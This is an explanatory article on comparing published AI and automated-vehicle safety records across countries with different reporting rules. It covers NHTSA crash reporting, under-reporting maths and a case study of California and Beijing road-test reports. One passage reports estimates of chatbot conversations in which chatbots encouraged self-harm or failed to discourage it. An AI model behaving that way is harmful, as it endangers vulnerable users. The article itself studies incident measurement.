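# Comparing AI safety records across countries with different reporting rules

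## What a published safety record contains and who compares them

A published safety record is the public information about a technology's failures, such as a regulator's file of individual crashes, a yearly count of malfunctions, or a database that editors build from news stories. Several jurisdictions now collect reports on AI systems, each under its own reporting regime, the rules on who must report what, to whom, how fast, and how much becomes public. Anyone who compares two of these records and finds a difference has to work out whether it comes from the systems, the rules, or both.

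No safety record includes every failure. Some events go unnoticed, some don't fit a legal definition, some are never reported, and some are reported but never published.

### From a crash to a line in a file

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E doing 72 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia ran into a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a stationary Toyota. The drivers of both stopped cars died. The Ford was running BlueCruise, a Level 2 automation system, which steers and controls speed while the driver is supposed to keep watch. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but cannot regulate, reconstructed what followed in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

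About two seconds after the impact, the car began an automatic emergency call. The call carried information on the restraint systems and the car's motion, but not on whether the driver assistance was switched on. Ford also collected driving data from some of its cars, but had not designed those programmes to transmit crash data, such as whether an air bag had fired. A month later, a state police officer asked an NTSB investigator whether the agency had any experience with BlueCruise. Ford learned that its system had been engaged in a double fatality only after the NTSB contacted it on 4 April. A week before the Philadelphia crash, another Mach-E in BlueCruise mode had killed a driver in San Antonio. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports pointed out in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks after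 it happened, from a social media post.

The law then determines which crashes must be reported. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States. Under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a company named in the order must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was struck. The Philadelphia crash plainly qualifies. But the duty starts only when the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly, so a lawsuit or news story counts even if the company hasn't verified it, but a company that never hears of a crash doesn't have to report it. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to close this gap by requiring any manufacturer that can monitor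 its cars to find and report their crashes.

Ford filed its report once it knew. NHTSA posts such reports in files that it updates monthly, and gives the month of the crash but not the day. Companies may claim confidentiality for three fields, including the narrative, which is the only place where a reader could learn how the crash unfolded. One crash can produce several reports, so counting lines does not give the number of crashes, but NHTSA adds an identifier so that users can match reports of the same crash. The NTSB also found that manufacturers differed in how many incidents they reported and in how they learned of them, and concluded that NHTSA's data are probably not comprehensive.

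### Incidents, hazards, thresholds and exposure

The usual reference point for definitions is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a survey of more than 30 standards and laws. They define an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm of one of four kinds:

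- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

A serious AI incident is an AI incident that leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide what "serious" means, so two countries can adopt the definition word for word and still count different events.

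An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and risks that have not yet produced any event. In San Antonio, moments before the Ford hit the stationary Honda, a woman driving a Chevrolet came up behind the Honda and changed lanes just in time. If an automated system had been driving the Chevrolet, this would have been an AI near miss, but NHTSA would not have received a report of it because its order covers only physical impacts.

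Counting near misses makes a large difference to the totals. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. A hospital that published only the harmful incidents would show less than a fifth as many as a similar hospital that published them all. AI records also differ in whether they include near misses. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the public AI Incident Database accepts alleged harm and near harm, while the EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents in which harm has occurred.

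Definitions also differ on whether the AI system must have contributed to the harm. The OECD's wording requires that the system led to the harm, at least indirectly. Whether it did in the Philadelphia crash is arguable, because the NTSB blamed a mix of the driver's impairment, probable phone use, speeding and overreliance on the automation. NHTSA's order does not require a causal link, only that the system was on.

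A reporting threshold is the severity or type of event at which a duty to report begins. NHTSA sets a lower threshold for automated driving systems, which do the whole driving task themselves, than for Level 2. Makers and operators of automated driving systems must also report crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, and many that only damaged property. In its May 2026 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget*, NHTSA estimated that it would receive about 5,425 crash reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2, even though carmakers have put Level 2 into millions of vehicles. Nearly half of the reports on automated driving systems concern minor crashes that a Level 2 manufacturer need not report, and operators of automated driving systems usually have far better data on what happened, so the counts don't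 show that the more automated cars crash more.

Turning a count into a rate requires a measure of exposure, which *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines as the opportunity for harm to occur. For cars, this is normally distance driven. For a chatbot, it might be the number of conversations in which users mention self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count depends on how readily people report, how much they use the system, and how often each use does harm. NHTSA does not require companies to report fleet size or mileage, so its file can't be used to separate these factors, and anyone calculating a crash rate needs exposure data from another source. The agency's notice states that the order is not designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards.

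### How reporting regimes differ

Governments generally make reporting mandatory for severe harm and voluntary for near misses, a pattern Wei and Heim found in their review of nine safety-critical US industries. A legal duty to report gives outsiders some reason to expect that the record includes events above the threshold, but it also gives companies a reason to look for exemptions. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

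Voluntary reporting schemes depend on trust. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes reporters' identities, and the aviation regulator mostly cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The railway regulator copied the design, again with NASA running the system, and 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Comparing the number of reports from the two schemes would show a good deal about labour relations and companies' willingness to take part, but almost nothing about whether trains are safer than planes.

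A second difference is whether a company writes the report or a machine sends the data. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more of them. After the Ford crashes, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any reportable crash. This would even out what companies know, but they would still write the reports. Automatic detection also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

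Safety records also differ in form. If a country publishes one line per event, readers can sort events by severity and remove those the other country would not have counted, which they can't do with only a total. But one line can cover many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. They estimated that these entries represented about 10,000 to 110,000 harmful conversations, because a few entries described whole populations of users.

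Finally, the authority may keep the reports to itself. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither the EU's AI Act nor the Californian and New York laws on advanced AI models require the public release of incident reports, so an empty public record from any of these places would be very weak evidence of safety. Secrecy can have benefits, however. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, presents the EU's aviation rules as a model. These rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, protect the reporter from punishment and require the removal of identifying details. Authorities may well learn of more events under such rules, while the public sees less about each.

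### How strict reporting can make a country look dangerous

Suppose countries A and B each have a fleet of driverless cars that covers 10 million kilometres in a year. A's cars crash 100 times and B's 200 times. Country A requires a report of every crash, even minor ones, and its cars notify their operators automatically. Country B requires a report only when someone goes to hospital, which happens in one crash out of ten, and its operators rely on customers and the police to tell them about crashes.

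| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that happened | 100 | 200 |
| Crashes above the reporting threshold | 100 | 20 |
| Crashes reported and published | 90 | 15 |
| Published crashes per million km | 9 | 1.5 |
| Actual crashes per million km | 10 | 20 |

A's cars crash half as often as B's, but on the published figures they look six times as dangerous. The reversal comes entirely from the capture share, the fraction of real events that ends up in the record, which is 90% in A and 7.5% in B. A capture share as high as A's is realistic, at least outside AI. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator.

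If A publishes one line per crash, a reader can pick out A's hospital cases, of which there would be about nine, and compare them with B's 15. This ranks A and B correctly, although B still looks better than it should because its operators miss a quarter of their cases. If A publishes only totals, the reader can't make this comparison.

### Who compares records

The comparison probably matters most to a regulator deciding whether to admit a system that has a track record only abroad. Many regulators are in this position. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no developer of the most advanced models and must govern models built elsewhere by companies they can neither license nor tax. A transport ministry considering a foreign robotaxi service is in a similar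 position. B's record is the dangerous one for such a regulator, because a short list of crashes looks reassuring.

Governments also often claim that their own industry is safer. In judging these claims, it helps to separate safety outcomes from safety arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses arrangements. Its criteria for incident reporting include a legal duty to report, explicit coverage of near misses, and official records, published since 2024, of how authorities received or handled specific incidents. A country that met all these criteria would do well in that assessment but badly in a simple count of incidents, because more of its incidents would be reported and published.

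Insurers want safety records to help them price policies. Wei and Heim list estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident data. In April 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, described NHTSA's order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. An insurer that relies on a misleading record to enter a new country will at least discover the mistake when claims come in.

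Negotiators have no such correction. In *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, the OECD lists comparable incident data as one benefit of the common reporting framework it published in 2025. Officials negotiating shared safety rules will want to know whether the other side's systems really fail less often. If they judge by published counts, the country with the strictest reporting appears to have the worst safety record, and the easiest way to improve its standing is to raise its reporting threshold.

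## Testing whether two records can be compared

Two published records can be compared if they count the same events in the same way, or if the reader can work out how much the differences in counting could change the result. The check starts with the question the comparison is meant to answer. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) call it a recurring mistake to start with whatever data are available instead of the decision the data are meant to support.

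### The checklist

1. State the question. Mengesha and colleagues use a fixed form that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event counts, and over what period. A regulator looking at two robotaxi services might ask: on driverless trips in city streets during 2025, how many crashes per million km sent someone to hospital?

2. Check that both records count the same kind of event. A disengagement, in which a test car switches from automated to manual driving, is not a crash, and a car with few disengagements may still crash often. Public databases of AI incidents differ too. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found only six data fields that two of the main ones had in common.

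3. Check that the reporting thresholds match. If they don't, and the records list individual events, keep only those above both thresholds. Where the wording makes an exact match impossible, do the comparison twice, with a narrow and a broad reading. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for crash reports from US operators of automated cars, which it compares with a national sample of crashes reported to the police. It uses two definitions of a police-reportable crash, one on either side of the uncertain line. A finding that holds under both doesn't depend on where the line falls.

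4. Check that the systems were in similar use. For cars this means similar places, road types and operating conditions, all of which appear in the *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations for crash-rate studies by researchers from Waymo, the IIHS, universities and other companies. If only one service drives on motorways, compare city streets alone.

5. Find the exposure, and make sure it covers the same vehicles, places and months as the events. Operators usually hold this figure, and they have an interest in the result. Public denominators can be shaky as well. Brame, Turner and Paternoster (2012), in *Surveying Residential Burglaries*, found that a state agency and the FBI disagreed by 18% about the population of Fayetteville, North Carolina, in 2009. Without any exposure data, an analyst can still compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes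 Differ* does, but the mix doesn't show who crashes more often.

6. Compare detection and publication. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six stages. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and report it, and then the database must pick up the report and judge it to be in scope. The losses multiply. If every stage keeps 90% of events in one country and 80% in another, the final records contain 53% and 26% of what happened.

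7. Calculate the two published rates, and then the range of true rates that chance and incomplete reporting leave open.

Two records should not be compared if their events, thresholds or conditions of use differ and they lack the detail needed to adjust for this. Unequal detection and publication are less of an obstacle, because analysts can calculate how much they affect the comparison.

### From published rates to true rates

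The number of published events equals the true rate times the exposure times the capture share. Dividing by the exposure gives

published rate = true rate × capture share

and for two countries

published rate of A ÷ published rate of B = (true rate of A ÷ true rate of B) × (capture share of A ÷ capture share of B).

The ratio of published rates equals the ratio of true rates only if both records capture the same share of crashes. That share doesn't have to be high, since two records that each miss 90% of crashes still rank their countries correctly. But a country that captures 90% of crashes will look twice as dangerous as an equally safe one that captures 45%. In the earlier example of two driverless fleets, the capture shares differed by a factor of 12, which was enough to reverse the ranking.

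Readers can't work out from a published count alone what share of events it includes. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (Brennan, Bannick and colleagues, 2021) starts from the standard model, in which events happen at random with an average number λ and each has a probability p of being recorded. The published count then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent random events, with mean λp. Because the distribution depends only on this product, many events with poor reporting can produce the same distribution of counts as few events with good reporting.

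Researchers sometimes use regression to separate λ from p, with some variables that should influence risk and others that should influence reporting. Brennan and colleagues simulated a simple case with one variable of each kind and 50 observations, whereas someone comparing two countries has only two. Even with 50, the estimates were too noisy to show whether reporting rose or fell as the reporting variable increased.

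The missing information has to come from outside the record. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) suggests adding a set of cases in which reporting is complete. An audit can also directly measure the share of incidents that a record captures. *Incident reporting systems*, a study of two hospital divisions, cites a chart review in which only 15% of the incidents found were also in the hospitals' reporting system. For robotaxis, an auditor could check a sample of insurance claims or hospital admissions against the published crash file, or compare the same system's figures under two sets of rules.

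### Working with a range

An audit rarely covers a whole country, so the analyst usually gets a range for the capture share. Economists call this partial identification, which means that the data and assumptions narrow an unknown quantity to a range but don't determine its exact value.

In a new example, country A publishes 40 events per million km, which is between 60% and 90% of the events that occur there. Country B publishes 10 per million km, which is between 10% and 90% of its events. A's true rate is then between 40 ÷ 0.9 = 44 and 40 ÷ 0.6 = 67, and B's is between 10 ÷ 0.9 = 11 and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100. Dividing A's lowest rate by B's highest gives 0.44, and dividing A's highest by B's lowest gives 6. A's systems could therefore fail less than half as often as B's, or up to six times as often, even though A publishes four times as many events per km.

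Better knowledge of B's capture share would settle the order, but only if it narrows the range in the right place:

| B's capture share | B's true rate per million km | Ratio A/B | Higher true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–90% | 11–100 | 0.44–6.0 | Unknown |
| 10–50% | 20–100 | 0.44–3.3 | Unknown |
| 20–90% | 11–50 | 0.89–6.0 | Unknown |
| 25–90% | 11–40 | 1.1–6.0 | A |
| 5–14% | 71–200 | 0.22–0.93 | B |

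The order of A and B is certain only if the whole range of estimates for the share of incidents B captures lies above 22.5% or below 15%. Above 22.5%, which is A's highest possible share (90%) divided by the published ratio of 4, A is certainly worse. Below 15%, which is A's lowest share (60%) divided by 4, B is certainly worse. A regulator with money for a single study should use it to find out whether B misses nearly all incidents, because the order is the same for any share above 22.5%.

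The same logic applies to other kinds of misreporting. *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024) shows that a lower maximum probability of a false answer gives tighter bounds on the truth.

Brame and colleagues applied the method to burglaries in ten North Carolina cities. A national survey of victims put the share who told the police in 2009 between 54.0% and 60.6%. Brame and colleagues divided each city's police count by both ends of this range, and also allowed for uncertainty about population and a small undercount in police statistics. All the rates below are per 100,000 people.

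| Comparison | Police figures | Range for the true rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte and Wilmington, 2009 | 1,051 and 1,184 | 1,655–1,967 and 1,925–2,216 | Unsettled |
| Charlotte and Raleigh, 2011 | 818 and 597 | 1,456–1,704 and 1,046–1,245 | Charlotte higher |
| Charlotte, 2009 and 2011 | 1,051 and 818 | 1,655–1,967 and 1,456–1,704 | Unsettled |
| Durham, 2009 and 2011 | 1,281 and 1,472 | 2,069–2,398 and 2,570–3,068 | Rise |

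These results assume that the reporting rate in each city falls within the national survey's margin of error. One reviewer found that inconceivable. Brame and colleagues replied that the few city surveys available, mostly from the 1970s, showed rates fairly close to the national ones. Their conclusion about Charlotte and Raleigh would still hold if the assumption were somewhat wrong, but not if victims reported 55% of burglaries in Charlotte and less than 40% in Raleigh.

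Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this trade-off the law of decreasing credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. It is more useful to start with assumptions that nearly everyone accepts and add stronger ones only if those don't settle how two countries rank. Assuming that the countries report equally well always gives a precise answer, but a less credible one.

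### Small counts

Chance widens the range further, especially when events are rare. If a fleet's record contains 10 crashes, the 95% Poisson interval for the expected number runs from 4.8 to 18.4, so the underlying rate could be half the observed rate or nearly double it. For 100 crashes, the interval runs from 81 to 122.

The two fleets in the earlier example published 9 and 15 hospital cases over equal distances. Even if both had the same long-run published rate, 24 cases would split at least this unevenly about 31% of the time. Poisson intervals are, if anything, too narrow for AI systems, because they assume that events are independent, and one faulty software update can cause the same failure across a whole fleet.

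Early research on automated cars had this problem. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports that studies with fewer than 20 crashes reached conflicting conclusions about whether the cars were safer than human drivers. A later study by Banerjee and colleagues used 42 crashes and concluded that automated cars were 15 to 4,000 times worse. The extra crashes did not establish that California's reports on automated cars and the national data on human drivers covered the same kinds of crash.

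A record with no events still puts an upper limit on the event rate. If the expected number of events is μ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−μ), which falls to 5% when μ is about 3. So if a fleet drives n km without an event, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Suppose human drivers on comparable roads cause one death per 100 million km. A service would have to drive about 300 million km without a death to establish by this rule that it is safer than human drivers. Ten million km without a death is compatible with a rate as high as 30 times the human one.

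The rule of three assumes that every event is reported. If only a share c of events is reported, the upper bound on the event rate becomes 3/(n × c). At 15% reporting, a record with no events rules out only rates above 20/n.

More driving reduces the uncertainty from chance but not the uncertainty from an unknown capture share. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which disappears as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain however large the sample gets. Suppose A's 40 events and B's 10 came from one million km each. Combining the Poisson intervals with the ranges for capture widens the possible ratio from 0.44–6 to about 0.17–17. With a hundred times the distance, it narrows to about 0.4–6.6, but more driving can never make it narrower than 0.44–6.

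Deaths are hard to hide and most regimes require reports of them, so the share captured is probably high and similar across countries, but there are few deaths to count. Minor crashes are plentiful, but the share captured depends heavily on sensors, reporting thresholds and willingness to report. It is often worth comparing countries on both measures. If both comparisons favor the same country, the result is more believable, and if they conflict, the first explanation to check is unequal capture of minor crashes.

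### Trends within one country

An analyst who follows one country over time doesn't need to know its capture share, as long as the share stays the same. If 30% of crashes reach the record in both years, the 30% cancels when the analyst divides one year's rate by the other's. If two countries' capture shares differ but each is stable, an analyst can likewise compare how fast the countries are improving, but can't tell from that comparison which one is safer now.

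If a method overstates harm by the same factor in two years, the percentage change between them is unaffected. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they estimate how often chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Working largely from OpenAI's published figures, they estimate that there were 2.4 million such conversations in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought support about self-harm rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so harm per conversation fell by almost half. They give only a 59% probability to the conclusion that use was growing while harm per use was falling.

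But the share of incidents that a record captures can change even when the rules stay the same. In the US victim survey, the share of household burglaries reported to the police dropped from 58.8% in 2010 to 52.0% in 2011. Together with the other uncertainties, weaker reporting could account for all of Charlotte's recorded fall of 22% between 2009 and 2011, so it is unclear whether burglaries there really fell. Durham's rise of 15% is smaller but still holds, because weaker reporting would have made the recorded rise smaller than the real one.

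AI records that depend on the news have a similar problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes two opposite biases in the AI Incident Database. Growing public interest in AI brings in more reports, while individual failures attract less coverage as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much larger. If so, the number of recorded incidents could stay flat while the actual number rises.

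Some corrections are possible. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search activity to help separate changes in risk from surges in attention. It also models the delay between an event and its report, which can last months. Without a correction for this delay, the most recent months nearly always look safer than they were.

A change in reporting rules can cause a break in series, which means the old and new figures are no longer comparable. If a new rule raises the capture share from 40% to 80%, the published rate doubles even though the true rate is unchanged. California recently replaced its reporting framework for automated vehicles, and Lin and colleagues warn that comparisons between the periods before and after must account for the change. If the old and new files both list individual events, an analyst may be able to recount them under the narrower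 definition. Otherwise, the authority has to apply both sets of rules at the same time for a while and measure the difference.

The growth of a new scheme can change report counts, just as a change of rules can. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, studied England's national system for reporting patient safety incidents. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, as the system spread, and about 1.09 million in a single year by 2013. They attributed the growth to staff's willingness to report and official emphasis on safety. Most new AI reporting schemes will probably go through a similar phase, and their early trends will be weak evidence about safety.

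### The argument over imperfect comparisons

Some of the people who know these records best oppose using them to rank systems. A record can be accurate and useful for spotting failures but still be unfit for ranking. When NHTSA first released its crash data, it said the data "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers". Lin and colleagues extend the point to deployed AI in general.

The English hospital data are the best evidence for this view. Regulators were already using reporting rates to judge hospitals, so Howell and colleagues tested whether the rates were associated with other measures. Using almost 400,000 reports from 2011, they found no significant association with mortality or patient satisfaction. Rates were higher where staff said their hospital encouraged reporting and lower where staff said it punished people involved in incidents, so a league table based on fewest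 reports would have favoured hospitals where people were afraid to speak up. The correlations with staff attitudes were weak, 0.26 at most, and mortality is only a rough guide to safety. Even with these limits, Howell and colleagues advise against using the reporting rate as a measure of safety.

Rankings can also make the record less complete. Once a low count earns a reward, everyone who files reports has a reason to file fewer, and the regulator misses failures it would otherwise have caught.

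The argument for using flawed records is that officials must decide with or without them. A ministry that refuses to look at a foreign robotaxi service's crash record must still admit or reject the service, and it will rely instead on the company's presentation and news stories, whose biases are harder to measure. Mengesha and colleagues model their method on epidemiology, which routinely deals with incomplete reports and populations of unknown size. They combine partial sources, attach a level of confidence to the result, and abstain when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. Even an abstention is useful because it shows which figure to demand next. Rough data are sometimes good enough. The police in Charlotte and Raleigh hear of little more than half of all burglaries, but under fairly modest assumptions their figures still show which city had more.

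Those who accept imperfect comparisons are right when the decision is where to inspect or what data to request, because the follow-up will expose a mistake. If a high rate turns out to reflect diligent reporting, the inspector has lost a few days. The sceptics are right about league tables, penalties and claims that one country's AI is safer than another's, unless the ranges for the true rates are clearly separate. Such judgements are rarely checked afterwards, and errors in them harm whoever reported most honestly.

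The hardest case is when someone must choose now between options whose ranges overlap. Manski argues that the decision-maker can apply a rule to the ranges themselves, without pretending to know which option is better. Suppose a city must license either operator A, whose true rate is between 44 and 67 events per million km, or operator B, whose true rate is between 11 and 100. The maximin rule picks the option with the less bad worst case, which is A, even though A publishes four times as many events. The minimax-regret rule compares how much worse each option could turn out to be than the other. The operators tie under this rule, because A could have up to 56 more events per million km than B (67 against 11), and B could have up to 56 more than A (100 against 44).

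If the city can divide the licences, the minimax-regret choice is to give half to each operator, which cuts the largest possible regret to 28. Both services would then also run on the city's streets and report under the same rules.

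## Road-test reports from California and Beijing, 2018 to 2020

Between 2018 and 2020, California and Beijing both published annual reports on companies testing self-driving cars on public roads. Baidu, the Chinese search company, and Pony.ai, a start-up, tested in both places. Comparing their records was difficult even though they reported to both authorities over roughly the same months, because neither of Beijing's first two reports showed how often test drivers had to take over from the software. California did publish that figure, but it was a poor guide to how well the cars drove.

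### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies to count disengagements. VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports* quotes the legal definition, which counts a disengagement when the technology fails or when safe operation requires the test driver to take "immediate manual control". Switching to manual to go to lunch does not count. Critics said the wording left companies leeway, since they must judge for themselves whether safety required the takeover.

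Each company filed a report by 1 January for the twelve months to the end of November. According to the California DMV (2020), the report had to give the number of disengagements, the circumstances and location of each, and the miles driven in autonomous mode on public roads. Companies did not have to report driving on test tracks, in other states or in simulation. A company's first report covered the period from the date of its permit to November of the following year, so it could span nearly two years and arrive long after the first tests.

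California enforced its reporting requirement to some extent. According to TechNode's *Baidu's autonomous cars disengage* (2018), eight companies, including Baidu and Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo, refiled their reports for 2017 after giving too little information on why disengagements had happened. Two companies that filed nothing for 2019 lost their permits. The California DMV (2019) received 48 reports for 2018, covering about 2.05 million miles. For 2019 it received 60, covering 2.88 million miles, but 24 of the 60 came from companies that hadn't tested on the state's roads.

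California therefore published both the events and the exposure, company by company. Anyone could calculate a rate, and journalists did so every year.

### Beijing's track tests and road reports

Beijing opened its roads to tests of self-driving cars in December 2017 under the Beijing Municipal Government's guiding opinions, *北京市关于加快推进自动驾驶车辆道路测试有关工作的指导意见（试行）*. Companies had to give the authority data on disengagements and accidents, and fit each car with a device that monitored the driver, the car's location and whether the automation was on. The guiding opinions did not require the authority to publish any of these data.

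Beijing also required companies to test on closed tracks before going on the road, for at least 5,000 km according to Xinhua's *Beijing releases licenses for self-driving car road testing* (2018). The cars then had to pass an assessment, which Pan (2018) described on Chinese national radio. Any of nearly 30 faults meant automatic failure, including causing an accident, ignoring a traffic light and rolling back more than 30 cm when starting off. California had no equivalent. In South China Morning Post's *Did Baidu really do better than Google's Waymo in California's self-driving report?*, the analyst Sam Abuelsamid gave this as a reason companies' results could not be compared across borders.

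The track requirement would affect a comparison even if both places had published disengagement rates. It keeps the weakest systems off Beijing's roads and moves many early failures to a track, where they don't enter the road record. Two equally good systems could then have different road records simply because one had its early failures on a track.

Baidu received its first road plates in Beijing on 22 March 2018. A year later, the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology published the city's first annual report, *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试2018年度工作报告*. It lists eight companies, 56 licensed vehicles and 153,565 km of testing. Baidu drove 139,888 km of that with 45 cars, Pony.ai drove 10,133 km with two, and none of the other six reached 2,500 km. The report does not include disengagements. Caroline Chen, an analyst at the research firm TrendForce, said in the South China Morning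 Post's *China's first report on self-driving cars won't tell you how safe they are* that the report was aimed more at demonstrating the city's progress.

The newspaper also took the report to mean there had been no accidents. By the rule of three, no accidents in 153,565 km is compatible with a rate as high as one per 51,000 km, even if every accident was reported.

The Beijing Innovation Center for Mobility Intelligent (BICMI), a government-affiliated research centre, published a separate, more detailed report that used data from the monitoring devices to describe 23 situations that had led to disengagements. In some, other cars barged into the test car's lane, drove the wrong way or pulled over unexpectedly. In another, cyclists blocked a single-lane road. These descriptions would help an engineer, but they don't show how often each situation occurred.

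### The figures in Beijing's 2019 report

BICMI released the report for 2019 on 2 March 2020, and press accounts of it disagree, partly about distance. VentureBeat wrote that 77 vehicles from 13 companies had covered 1.04 million km during 2019, but that is the total for 2018 and 2019 combined. Zhang (2020), in *Self-driving road test report shows 12 firms drove 880,000 km in Beijing*, gives 1,040,200 km by 77 vehicles from 13 companies up to the end of 2019, and 886,600 km by 73 vehicles from 12 companies in 2019 alone. Xinhua's *Self-driving vehicles run over 1 million km in Beijing* (2020) is consistent with these figures. Dividing a count of events from 2019 by the two-year distance would give a rate about 15% too low.

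TechNode reported at the time that Beijing had now provided the number of disengagements, but the article contains only percentages. According to the report, 14% of disengagements were due to shortcomings of the system or its algorithms. The other 86% happened because someone was replacing data-recording equipment, changing the planned route or taking a break. VentureBeat gives the same split and adds that BICMI did not break the numbers down by company. A BICMI representative declined TechNode's request for more information. None of these accounts contains a total or a rate, and neither can be calculated from the percentages alone.

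Synced's *Beijing Self-Driving Vehicle Road Tests Topped One Million Km in 2019* (2020) reports 34 hardware and software failures, or one per 3,929 km, and 16 collisions, or one per 8,350 km, over 133,600 km on closed tracks. The failure count leaves out those that engineers could fix quickly, and the collisions include scrapes against kerbs and simulated pedestrians. Because these figures come from closed tracks, they don't supply the missing rate, and California's reports, which exclude track driving, have no equivalent.

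The 14% shows how much the two definitions differed. Most of the events in Beijing's other 86% would not have counted as disengagements in California. If Beijing had published a total, a reader who divided it by the distance driven and compared the result with California's rates would have thought Beijing's cars about seven times worse than they were under California's definition.

Even the 14% may not match California's category exactly. VentureBeat describes it as mechanical or software failure, while TechNode's description includes takeovers after reckless driving by other cars. California also counted those takeovers if safety required the driver to step in.

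Beijing's authority was by then collecting most of the data needed for a proper comparison. The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试管理实施细则（试行）*, issued in December 2019, defines a disengagement as any exit from autonomous mode. It required monthly reports of the distance driven, the number of disengagements and the data recorded in the 90 seconds before each one. The form separates critical causes, such as a sensor fault or a misread obstacle, from non-critical ones, such as a driver's phone call or reaching the end of the permitted road. The bureau's November 2020 revision kept this division but made the reports quarterly. An official with these forms could have counted Beijing's events under something close to California's definition, but outsiders could see none of those events.

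### Quartz's estimate for Baidu

With no rate from Beijing, journalists borrowed one. In 2019, Quartz's *Want to know how well China's autonomous cars are driving?* took Baidu's Californian figure for 2018, one disengagement per 331 km, and applied it to the company's distance in Beijing:

139,888 km ÷ 331 km per disengagement ≈ 423 disengagements.

Quartz rounded this to "more than 400" and warned that conditions in Beijing were different. The division is correct, but Baidu's Californian rate is based on only about 88 disengagements in 29,118 km. Allowing for chance alone, the expected number for Beijing is between about 340 and 520. The assumptions needed to apply the Californian rate to Beijing matter far more than this uncertainty.

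| Assumption | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The tests took place in similar months | California's year ran from December 2017 to November 2018; Baidu's Beijing tests began in late March 2018 | Reasonable |
| Both places measured distance in the same way | California counted only autonomous driving; Beijing's table gives "total test mileage" | Probably a small error |
| Baidu reported every disengagement in California | The definition left room for judgement | Somewhat doubtful |
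| Roads and traffic were equally difficult | Beijing's test roads were on the outskirts, but other drivers there were unpredictable | Doubtful |
| The cars ran the same software | In Beijing, a major upgrade meant applying again for permission to test | Doubtful |
| The tests had the same purpose | A company may look for hard situations in one place and pile up distance in another | Doubtful |
| Drivers had the same instructions | No common standard existed for when to take over | Doubtful |
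| The rate stayed constant as the distance grew | Baidu's rate had changed greatly within 2017 | Very doubtful |

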